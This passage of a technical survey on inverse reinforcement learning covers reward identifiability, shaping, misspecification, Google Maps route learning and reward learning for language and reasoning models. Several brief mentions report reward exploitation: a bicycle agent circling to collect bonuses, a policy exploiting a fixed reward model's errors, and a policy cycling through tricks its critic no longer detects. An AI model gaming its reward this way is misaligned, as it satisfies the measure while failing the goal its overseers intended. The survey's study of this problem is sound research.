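| DIFO | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AIRL | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
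| ValueDICE | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| DRAIL | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

LFIRL had the highest Pearson correlation on five of the six tasks, though its lead over ML-IRL on the pen task was only 0.01. IQ-Learn's correlations are far below the 0.99 that its developers reported on Hopper. The tasks differ, but different people also tuned the method. The comparison also leaves out PIRO, which shares its lead author with LFIRL and had already outscored ML-IRL. The claim that LFIRL matches or beats the best methods therefore holds only for the baselines its developers chose.

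A high correlation doesn't guarantee a usable reward either. In the large maze, LFIRL's reward had a correlation of 0.84 with the true one, but policies trained on it succeeded only 31 per cent of the time. In the medium maze, the figures were 0.76 and 39 per cent. The larger mazes are hard to explore, so part of the failure may come from Soft Actor-Critic rather than the reward.

All the methods received the same number of demonstrations on each task: 2,000 in the mazes, 200 for Push-T and the pen, and 19 in the kitchen. Many earlier tests of ML-IRL and IQ-Learn used only one demonstration. LFIRL needs dense data because it learns the slopes of Q only near actions the expert took. Its overall performance fell when Chen and colleagues used half the demonstrations, and fell further with a quarter. They call this dependence the method's main limitation. A loop-based learner can partly make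 up for missing demonstrations by trying actions in the environment, but LFIRL cannot check its Q-values where there is no expert data.

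## Is the recovered reward the one the expert had?

A reward can reproduce an expert's behaviour perfectly without being the expert's own. The extreme case is the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a constant reward can't explain every behaviour if the agent is soft, meaning that it also earns a reward for randomness. In the two-state example, where Left earns $a$ at once and Right earns $b$ one step later, a soft agent with zero rewards goes each way half the time, so zero rewards can't explain an expert who goes Right 80 per cent of the time.

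Behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the reward either. A Boltzmann policy depends only on the product $\beta Q^*$. Doubling every reward doubles $Q^*$, and halving the sharpness $\beta$ restores the original probabilities. An observer therefore can't tell a careful expert with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Similarly, doubling both the rewards and the entropy weight of a soft agent leaves its policy unchanged. Most methods fix $\beta$ or the entropy weight at 1, which sets the scale by convention.

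### Potential shaping

Two rewards can also look like quite different goals and still produce the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attached an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and added the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal. To prove it, subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

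$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Bigl[r'(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward $r'$, with $Q^*-\Phi$ as the Q-function. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-function for $r'$ is $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The Q-values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so neither the best action nor a Boltzmann policy changes. The same proof works for the soft Q-function, because subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from every Q-value in a state also lowers their log-sum-exp by $\Phi(s)$.

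The driver's map has three states. Give junction A a potential of 5, junction B a potential of 10 and home a potential of 0. With a discount of 0.9 and roadworks that turn back one attempt in five, the numbers are:

| Road | Reward | Shaped reward | Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, A to home | −10 | −15 | −10 | −15 |
| Side street, A to B | −3 | 0.1 | −8.05 | −13.05 |
| Local road, B to home | −5 | −15 | −5 | −15 |

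A driver with the shaped reward slightly enjoys the side street and hates the local road, but drives home exactly as the original driver does.

If the roadworks turn back six attempts in ten, the motorway is the better choice under the true reward, as before. But an agent trained on the shaped rewards in the table values the side street at −11.5 and the motorway at −15, so it keeps taking the side street. The error comes from storing one number per road. The 0.1 for the side street is an average of 1 for reaching B and −3.5 for ending back at A, weighted by the old probabilities. A reward that kept these two numbers separate would average −1.7 under the new roadworks, and the agent would switch to the motorway.

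Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change that preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle simulation that shows how other bonuses can fail. The agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal but paid no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. When bonuses come from a potential and there is no discounting, they add up to zero around any closed loop.

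In a fixed environment, more rewards are equivalent. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling, and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave each action's average reward unchanged. If only the optimal policies must stay the same, even more changes are allowed, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all of them. For example, lowering the motorway's reward from −10 to −100 doesn't change the driver's best route, but it makes the motorway a much worse second choice.

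### What a second environment adds

For a soft-optimal expert, one can write down every reward that fits. Rearranging the formula for the soft policy gives

$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),$$

where $\tau$ is the entropy weight. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any choice of $V$ gives a valid reward, with $V$ as its soft value function. With 100 states and four actions there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent probabilities, because the four in each state add up to 1, and the missing 100 numbers are the values of the states. Collecting more demonstrations in the same environment doesn't help, since the formula already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy.

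The expert's reward is hard to recover because a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues show that observing a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor, or different dynamics, can separate the two. In the two-state example, the first expert's behaviour gives $0.9b-a=1.386$. If a second expert with a discount factor of 0.5 goes Right 68 per cent of the time, then $0.5b-a=0.77$. Subtracting gives $0.4b=0.616$, so $b=1.54$ and $a=0$.

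In general, this determines the reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough. Here the constant is fixed too, because the episode ends and is worth nothing afterwards. The environments differ enough if no two non-constant value functions have the same effect on rewards in both. Cao and colleagues note that estimation errors are magnified when this condition almost fails. If the experts' discounts were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.02 in the difference between their log-odds would change $b$ by 2. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error would change $b$ by 0.05.

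A deadline can help identify the reward, just as a second environment can. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the shaping terms add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting term is the same for every path, but the final term depends on where the agent ends up, so shaping changes behaviour as the deadline approaches. If the reward function is the same at every step and the observer sees these changes, the potential can no longer be chosen arbitrarily.

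Kim, Shiragur and colleagues worked out when an expert's behaviour is enough to identify its reward, assuming the expert is soft-optimal and transitions are deterministic. With a fixed starting state, behaviour always determines the total reward of each path, up to a constant. It also determines the reward of each state and action if every state-action pair can be reached from every other, the horizon is long enough, and the lengths of the environment's loops have no common factor greater than 1. If an agent can only alternate between two groups of states, for instance, a bonus in one group and a matching penalty in the other cancel out. Allowing the agent to stay put in even one state prevents this. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences from its behaviour in a maze to let the mouse stand still.

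Random transitions can make the reward unrecoverable. Suppose every action is equally likely to lead to any state. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest, no action makes the agent more likely to reach it, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal this preference. Cao and colleagues extend the deadline result to random transitions, provided the agent's actions differ enough in how they affect the time it spends in each state.

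### Which reward does gradient descent return?

A gradient method returns one reward even when many fit the demonstrations, and details of the method determine which. In the two-state example with a single expert, the gradient always points along the same line in the space of $a$ and $b$, so descent moves straight from the starting point to the nearest pair with $0.9b-a=1.386$. The table shows where it stops for three set-ups. The last column shows how a soft agent with the learned reward behaves after the environment changes so that going Right ends the episode with no reward.

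| Set-up | $a$ | $b$ | Goes Right, original | Goes Right, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1.54 | 80% | 50% |
| Start at $a=b=0$ | −0.77 | 0.69 | 80% | 68% |
| Start at $a=b=1$ | 0.18 | 1.74 | 80% | 46% |
| Start at zero, with $b=10b'$ | −0.02 | 1.52 | 80% | 50% |

A very light penalty on the squares of $a$ and $b$ gives the same result as starting from zero, because both select the shortest solution. Changing the units of $b$ brings the answer close to the truth only because the true reward lies entirely in $b$. With a neural network, the architecture and the random starting weights also determine which solution is selected, but their effect is much harder to see.

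Assuming a particular form for the reward can narrow the possible solutions to one. If the reward depends only on the state, Left and Right give the same immediate reward, which cancels, and the only solution is $b=1.54$. But if the assumption is false, the method can recover the wrong reward. For example, if the expert actually dislikes going Left, with $a=-0.5$, the true $b$ is 0.98, but the state-only method still returns 1.54.

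In an unchanged environment, the choice matters less for soft-optimal experts. If the model of the expert is right and the fit is exact in every state, all the remaining rewards rank policies the same way, so training a stronger optimiser on any of them is safe. But with finite data the fit is rarely exact everywhere. The gradient of the soft likelihood depends only on the states that the expert or the learner visits, so it gives no information about the others. In the tree with a million leaves and a separate reward for each, suppose training raises the reward at the expert's leaf to 5, while a leaf that neither visited stays at its initial 6. The policy used in training never finds that leaf, but a stronger optimiser will, and it will leave the expert's path to reach it.

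### Averaging over the rewards that fit

A learner can work with the whole feasible set of rewards instead of letting the optimiser choose one. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) divide existing methods into three groups. Most methods return some reward from the set without guaranteeing that it is the right one. Worst-case methods look for the policy that loses least under the least favourable reward, which can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. The third group looks for the policy that does best on average over the set. A policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so this policy can be found by optimising for the average reward.

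The average depends on how the method weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies, because a random reward from this range can be more likely to make one policy optimal than another. They instead limit the size of the value function and of the gaps between actions, and prove that every policy then gets equal weight. For an optimal expert, the resulting average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the other actions in each state the expert visits. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, it is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, which is the reward in Cao and colleagues' formula with $\tau=1$ and $V=0$.

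Computing this average requires no planning or knowledge of the dynamics. For an optimal expert, the demonstrations only have to include each state on the expert's paths once. If there are 100 such states and the rarest appears in one trajectory in twenty, about 150 trajectories are enough to include them all with 95 per cent confidence.

The drawback is that an agent maximising the average reward mostly repeats the expert's actions. For the driver, the average reward is 1 for the side street, 1 for the local road, 1 for each step spent at home, and 0 for the motorway. Taking the side street is then worth 10 and taking the motorway 9, however often the roadworks turn the driver back. Lazzati and Metelli found something similar on a 10-by-10 grid where the new environment reversed the direction of every movement action. The agent largely repeated the expert's actions, although they now moved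 it the opposite way. Repeating them may be reasonable when nothing else is known about the goal, but it loses much of the advantage over cloning.

Keeping the whole set of possible rewards can be more useful than averaging it. The driver's old behaviour shows only that $\theta$, the number of minutes a euro is worth, is above 1.02. With the worse roadworks, a driver with $\theta$ below about 2.2 takes the motorway, and one with a higher $\theta$ takes the side street. An observer who keeps the full range can see that the evidence doesn't settle which route the driver will take, and that watching the driver on one such evening would. When no further observation is possible, the learner can hedge across the possible rewards. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) do this with PG-BROIL, a policy gradient method, and report that it imitates better than earlier methods.

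### Learning from several imperfect experts

More demonstrators can shrink the feasible set even when none of them is optimal. *Reward Compatibility* defines a feasible set for one expert who falls short of the optimum by an amount within a known range. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several such experts. Demonstrator $k$ comes with a limit $\epsilon_k$, and a reward $r$ stays in the set only if

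$$\max_\pi J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_k,r)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ earns. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. They prove that it can come close to the set for an optimal expert if the demonstrators cover enough of the task between them, even if each one is poor.

One experiment used 20-by-20 grids with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The score measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. It dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all twenty. A maximum entropy baseline barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the pooled data, in which most demonstrators missed any given shortcut.

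This score can't rule out a constant reward, which would get a perfect zero. Constant rewards also satisfy every constraint, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues warn that a solver may return one. Their method avoids this by picking the reward in the set that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy assumed to be worse. They also trained a language model to judge chains of arithmetic tool calls, using up to five demonstrators who each knew one tool. It rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the baseline and 50 per cent for a constant reward. Someone still has to supply the limits $\epsilon_k$, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

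### When the model of the expert is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the expert's reward leads to behaviour. Without that knowledge, the reward is far more ambiguous. A driver who takes the side street might dislike tolls and always pick the best route. The driver might instead like tolls and always pick the worst route, which leads to the same choice because minimising the negated reward is the same as maximising the original. Or the driver might have no preferences and take the side street out of habit.

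Armstrong and Mindermann asked in 2018 whether a learner could infer both the reward and the expert's way of reasoning by preferring the simplest joint explanation. They proved that this approach always allows degenerate solutions, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The toll example suggests why simplicity helps little, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs to the description. Some knowledge of the expert's rationality has to come from outside the demonstrations.

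Researchers have built models of the expert with more realistic discounting and attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the recovered reward, and more accurate models reduced them. But no model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much modelling error the method can tolerate.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this with a distance between rewards called STARC. Among all versions of a reward that differ by shaping or by shifts between next states, STARC picks the one with the smallest sum of squares and rescales it to length 1. Half the distance between the two rescaled rewards is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

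By this measure, assuming the wrong sharpness or entropy weight is harmless. If the expert has $\beta=2$ and the learner assumes 1, the learned rewards can be twice as large as the true ones, but the ranking of policies is the same. The scale still matters if someone later trains a soft agent on the learned reward with a fixed entropy bonus, because the agent will act less randomly than it would under the true reward.

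Even a small error in the discount factor can produce a reward that reverses the expert's preference. Suppose Left gives a reward of 898.6 now and Right gives 1,000 one step later. With a discount of 0.9, Right is worth 900, so the soft expert goes Right 80 per cent of the time. A learner that knows Right's reward but assumes a discount of 0.91 infers a reward of 908.6 for Left, about 1 per cent too high. An agent with that reward and the expert's real discount goes Left almost every time. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount is wrong at all, the STARC distance between the recovered reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

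The same holds for the transition probabilities. If an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 1,000 or −1,000, its average is zero. A learner that estimates the chance of the good outcome at 51 per cent computes an average of 20.

No continuous model of the expert can guarantee a good reward after a small error in the policy, because weak but opposite preferences can produce almost the same policy. A soft agent that values Right 0.01 above Left picks Right 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. Telling them apart by two standard errors takes about 40,000 observed choices.

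These results concern the worst case over all possible rewards, and they depend on large amounts that nearly cancel or on preferences too weak to detect. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward remains among them. In the example with the wrong discount, if the reward for Right could be at most 2, the same error would change the inferred reward for Left by at most 0.02. They also suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data and training policies with methods that allow for errors in the reward.

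### How to test a recovered reward

The most common test is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return under the true reward in the same environment. This shows whether the learned reward is good enough for imitation, but not whether it is the expert's, because imitation doesn't require the expert's real preferences. The shaped reward for the driver and every learned reward in the two-state table pass this test perfectly.

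Correlation with the true reward tests the learned reward directly, but the result depends on what is compared. Across the driver's three roads, the shaped reward has a Pearson correlation of only 0.72 with the true reward, even though the two are equivalent. Conversely, in the example with the wrong discount, the true and learned rewards are both higher for Right than for Left, so their rank correlation is perfect even though the policy is reversed.

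Ranking whole trajectories by their discounted totals avoids both problems. Shaping adds the same constant to every trajectory that starts in the same state and ends where the potential is zero, so their ranking doesn't change. In the discount example, the true totals are 898.6 for Left and 900 for Right, while the learned totals are 908.6 and 900, so the comparison reveals the reversal. The choice of trajectories still matters. If half are good and half are terrible, a reward can score well just by separating the two groups, even if it doesn't help choose among the good ones. This may partly explain why the maze rewards with high correlations in the 2026 comparison often led to poor policies.

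Re-training in a changed environment is the most direct test of whether a reward transfers, but it covers only the change tested. If the roadworks turn back three attempts in ten, agents trained on the driver's true and shaped rewards both still take the side street, but at six in ten they choose different roads. The test also needs a second agent trained on the true reward in the new environment, as in the test with the disabled ant. Otherwise, a poor result could mean that the new task is hard to learn.

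All three tests need the true reward, which researchers have when they program the expert themselves. With a human expert, they can still check whether the learned reward predicts the person's behavior in an environment not used for fitting.

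## How far do these methods scale in practice?

Most of the experiments so far used grids, mazes or simulated robots, with experts that researchers had programmed. Road routing and text generation have far more states, and people supply many of the demonstrations. In both, the learner knows exactly where each action leads, since a turn leads onto the next road and a new word is added to the end of the text. This reduces the computation needed for planning. The learner can search for the best route in road routing, but it has to sample in text generation.

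### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

In the 2008 taxi-route study, Ziebart and colleagues treated Pittsburgh's road segments, about 300,000 of them, as states and the 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. They believed this was the largest IRL problem yet studied, by amount of demonstration data. Each trip has its own destination and so its own decision process, but all trips share one set of reward weights.

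The reward had only 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each type of road and the turns of each type, from straight on to hard right. The inner solve consisted of the backward and forward sweeps of maximum entropy IRL. The predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's route by distance in 53.0 per cent of test trips, compared with 43.1 per cent for the fastest route.

People can interpret the learned costs because there are so few weights. Converted into seconds, these costs include 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which penalises routes made up of many short roads.

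### A planning horizon for the world's roads

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, worked with 200 million states and about 110 million training routes. Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), combines a cheap planner with an expensive one. The cheap one is Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search, which finds the best total reward $V_0(s)$ from every road to the destination. The expensive one is the soft planner from maximum entropy IRL, which considers every route. RHIP runs it for only $H$ sweeps, starting from Dijkstra's values:

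$$V_h(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s,a)+V_{h-1}(s')},\qquad h=1,\dots,H.$$

The modelled driver chooses at random for $H$ roads, favouring those with higher values, and then follows the best route to the destination.

RHIP reduces to different earlier methods depending on its horizon $H$. With $H=0$, the driver always takes the best route, as in maximum margin planning if the margin counts as part of the reward. With $H=1$, the driver follows a Boltzmann policy on $Q^*$, and with an infinite horizon, RHIP becomes maximum entropy IRL.

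In the earlier example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a road out of A. If those two split at the next junction, a driver planning with a horizon of 1 takes each road out of A half the time. With a horizon of 2, the soft planner counts both routes beyond the split, so the driver takes each of the three routes a third of the time. With a horizon of 10, a split 20 junctions away doesn't affect the choice of road out of A.

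In tests by Barnes and colleagues, training with a horizon of 10 gave the highest accuracy and was 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that drivers may also consider all the options nearby and simplify the rest of the trip.

A finite horizon also prevents the loss from becoming infinite, as it can in maximum entropy IRL. Suppose every junction offers two roads, each with cost $c$. There are $2^n$ routes of $n$ roads, each with weight $e^{-cn}$, so their total weight is $(2e^{-c})^n$. If $c$ is below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, this total grows with $n$, and the model gives more weight to driving endlessly than to arriving. Barnes and colleagues proved that, in general, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated rewards between non-destination roads must stay below 1 for the loss to be finite. In their maximum entropy runs, they managed the problem by carefully choosing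 starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

### Fitting the graph into memory

Graphics processors work fastest on regular tables, so the program gives each state a row with the same number of columns for outgoing turns. One complicated junction therefore adds empty columns to all the other rows. Barnes and colleagues split states with many exits into several states with fewer, and merged any state with only one exit into the next. In their test regions, this cut the table from about 610,000 entries to 255,000 and made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy. Merging sums the roads' features, which is exact for a linear reward but approximate for a neural network.

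They also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. Rewards trained in one region predicted routes less accurately in others. Even with these savings, the final global model took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

Several other ideas failed. Arnoldi iteration, a faster way to compute eigenvectors, was numerically unstable because values far from the destination are tiny and the available software couldn't work with their logarithms. Solving the forward sweep directly as a system of linear equations helped only on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes. An unpadded table format, which avoids the empty columns, was 50 times slower in the first test city.

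### What improved the routes?

The table shows the percentage of driving routes in nine test cities that each combination of planner and reward predicted exactly. Predicting the fastest route was exactly right for 40.3% of routes, and adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7%.

| Planner | Linear reward | Neural network | One parameter per edge | Network plus edge parameters |
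|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Boltzmann on $Q^*$ | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

With RHIP, replacing the linear reward model with the largest one raised the score by almost five points. With the largest reward model, the choice among the last three planners changed the score by less than half a point. RHIP's lead over the next-best method had a p-value of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call both leads statistically significant and argue that their test is conservative, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The stronger case for RHIP is that it reaches this accuracy in less time.

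In the global test, the largest reward function had 360 million parameters, compared with 3,900 for the linear one and 144,000 for the network. Barnes and colleagues report that it raised the share of exactly matched driving routes from 42.8 per cent with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For two-wheelers, which they tested only in the nine cities, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent. About half the driving routes still differ somewhere from the driver's, although an exact match is a strict test for a trip of about a hundred road segments.

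Some of the edge parameters correct errors in the map rather than describe what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate never closes. Drivers used the road, so the learner gave it a large positive correction. This improves the route, but the correction would be wrong if someone fixed the map or shut the gate.

Google Maps uses the learned reward to choose routes. The system can calculate the reward of every edge once, store the results, and answer each route request with a fast graph search. A table of action probabilities would be 200 million times as large as the stored rewards because it would need separate entries for each destination.

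### Text as a decision process

In a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one), which is added to the text to form the next state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, so no planner can visit them all. But the learner can start from any prefix without a simulator, and the model already gives a probability for each possible next token.

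Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a model on demonstrations, maximises the probability of each token in the expert's text given the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning, so errors can compound when the model predicts new tokens from its own earlier output.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the inner solve by adapting IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function and reads the reward off it. They treat the model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, as Q-values. The loss, averaged over the expert's tokens, is

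$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\bigl[V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\bigr]^2,$$

where $V(s)$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in square brackets is the implied reward, up to scale, so the second term penalises large rewards.

If every prefix had its own parameters and every prompt had one demonstrated answer, this penalty would have no effect on the policy. Adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix changes $V$ but not the probabilities, so $V$ can take whatever value makes the reward zero. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and $\gamma=1$. Setting $V$ to 1.61 before the first token, 0.92 before the second and zero at the end makes both rewards zero. With one answer per prompt, any benefit must therefore come from the network having to produce suitable values for many prefixes with the same weights.

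Wulfmeier and colleagues tested models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. The method gave small gains in task performance over fine-tuning and larger gains in output diversity. For the largest model, an update took 1.36 seconds instead of 1.03. An online version, which also trains on the model's own text, took another 1.82 seconds to generate that text. It made the outputs more diverse but barely improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that a model that can only add tokens can't undo a mistake, so it gains little from practising recovery.

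### A reward trained against the model's own answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, treat a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. The policy earns a reward and pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. The inner problem then has a known solution,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

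Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under this policy gives the familiar gradient: the reward's derivative on expert answers minus its derivative on the model's answers, all divided by $\beta$. Reinforcement learning is still needed, because there are too many possible answers to add up their probabilities.

With an unrestricted reward, IRL has the same optimum as fine-tuning, because almost any policy can result from some reward. Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of IRL with three equally likely answers, only the third of which appears in the data. Fine-tuning raises that answer's probability to 100 per cent. Limiting the reward to between 0 and $2\beta$ stops IRL at 79 per cent.

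Of the two versions tested, the explicit one trains a separate reward model and takes about as much compute as two rounds of fine-tuning plus generating the answers. In the experiment, a 1-billion-parameter reward model was trained once on all the demonstrations, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy was then trained on that reward. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored this policy higher than a fine-tuned one. The scoring model had also been used to select the 10,000 demonstrations, though both policies were trained on the same selection.

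The implicit version uses $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, so it needs only one model and one round of fine-tuning plus generation. It raises the log-probability of the expert's answer and lowers that of a generated one. If the generated answers come from the current model, the gradient from lowering their log-probability averages to zero because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, and only the fine-tuning gradient remains. The practical algorithm behaves differently because it reuses answers from an earlier version of the model and applies a logistic loss to each pair.

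On an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the implicit version raised the average score on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that Li and colleagues show is a special case of theirs, reached 61.02. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the implicit version raised the average from 37.27 to 37.69, while further fine-tuning left it unchanged.

These rewards differ from the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learn from comparisons. People choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choices from the difference between the two rewards. IRL instead assumes that the demonstration deserves a higher reward than the learner's own answer, even if the learner's answer is better. Comparisons can show which of two poor answers is less bad, or that an answer is better than the expert's, while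 demonstrations only set a standard to match. A preference-based reward model also usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Many IRL methods keep updating the reward against the policy's latest answers. Like demonstrations, comparisons leave the level of the reward undetermined, because the predicted choices depend only on differences in reward.

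### When the demonstrations leave out the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, but many data sets contain only final answers. The likelihood of an expert's answer is therefore a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that this sum is impractical to compute, so they learn a reward for answers and use reinforcement learning to find reasoning that leads to good ones. The usual alternative to a learned reward is a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, but many tasks have none.

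RARO uses one language model in two roles. As a critic, the model is given an expert's answer and a generated answer to the same question and is trained to pick the expert's, though it can declare a tie. As a policy, it earns a reward when the critic picks the generated answer and a smaller one for a tie. Each update trains both roles on a batch of samples, which avoids a full inner solve. The critic also trains on old answers because, without them, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic had stopped detecting.

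*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) uses a separate judge that scores one answer at a time. The reward is the judge's estimated probability that the answer came from the reference data. Because the judge is separate, it can be larger than the policy.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the expert's full reasoning to train a critic that can score each token. A generated chain of reasoning counts as a good example if its final answer agrees with the expert's. Wrong answers and deliberately corrupted expert reasoning serve as bad examples. On mathematics problems, agreeing with the expert is nearly the same as being correct, so the critic gets much of the information a verifier would provide.

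The table shows percentage accuracy on tasks whose answers a program can check. Countdown requires an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, and the chemistry task requires the formula of a molecule written in a text notation.

| Task | Source | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B model | Fanconi and colleagues | 70.1 | 85.8 | – |
| Countdown, 1.5B model | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
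| Harder mathematics, 7B model | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown in code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Molecular formulas | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The gains over fine-tuning are large, but the fine-tuned models in the last five rows learned from answers without reasoning, so the gap there reflects the value of both reasoning and the learned reward. Multiplication is the clearest case, since few people could multiply two four-digit numbers without intermediate steps. For molecular formulas, where reasoning seems to matter less, fine-tuning did best.

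Fanconi and colleagues tested three versions of their reward, and the best one reached 85.8. The version that scored every token reached 38.4 on the same task. Using the best version for each combination of model and data set, their method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations.

The judge clearly outperformed the verifier on molecular formulas, but its leads on multiplication and Countdown are within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained with the judge for longer. They suggest that a judge can still rank the sampled answers when all of them are wrong, a case in which a verifier provides no signal.

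This performance takes extra computation. On Countdown in code, accuracy rose from 71.8 per cent with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to 87.8 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one. RARO needed more training steps than training with a verifier to reach similar accuracy on Countdown, and its critic also has to generate reasoning.

### Poems and grant abstracts

These methods are mainly used on tasks without a verifier. Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on published poems. GPT-5 chose the model's poems over the human originals 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for a fine-tuned model, although the scores swung up and down during training.

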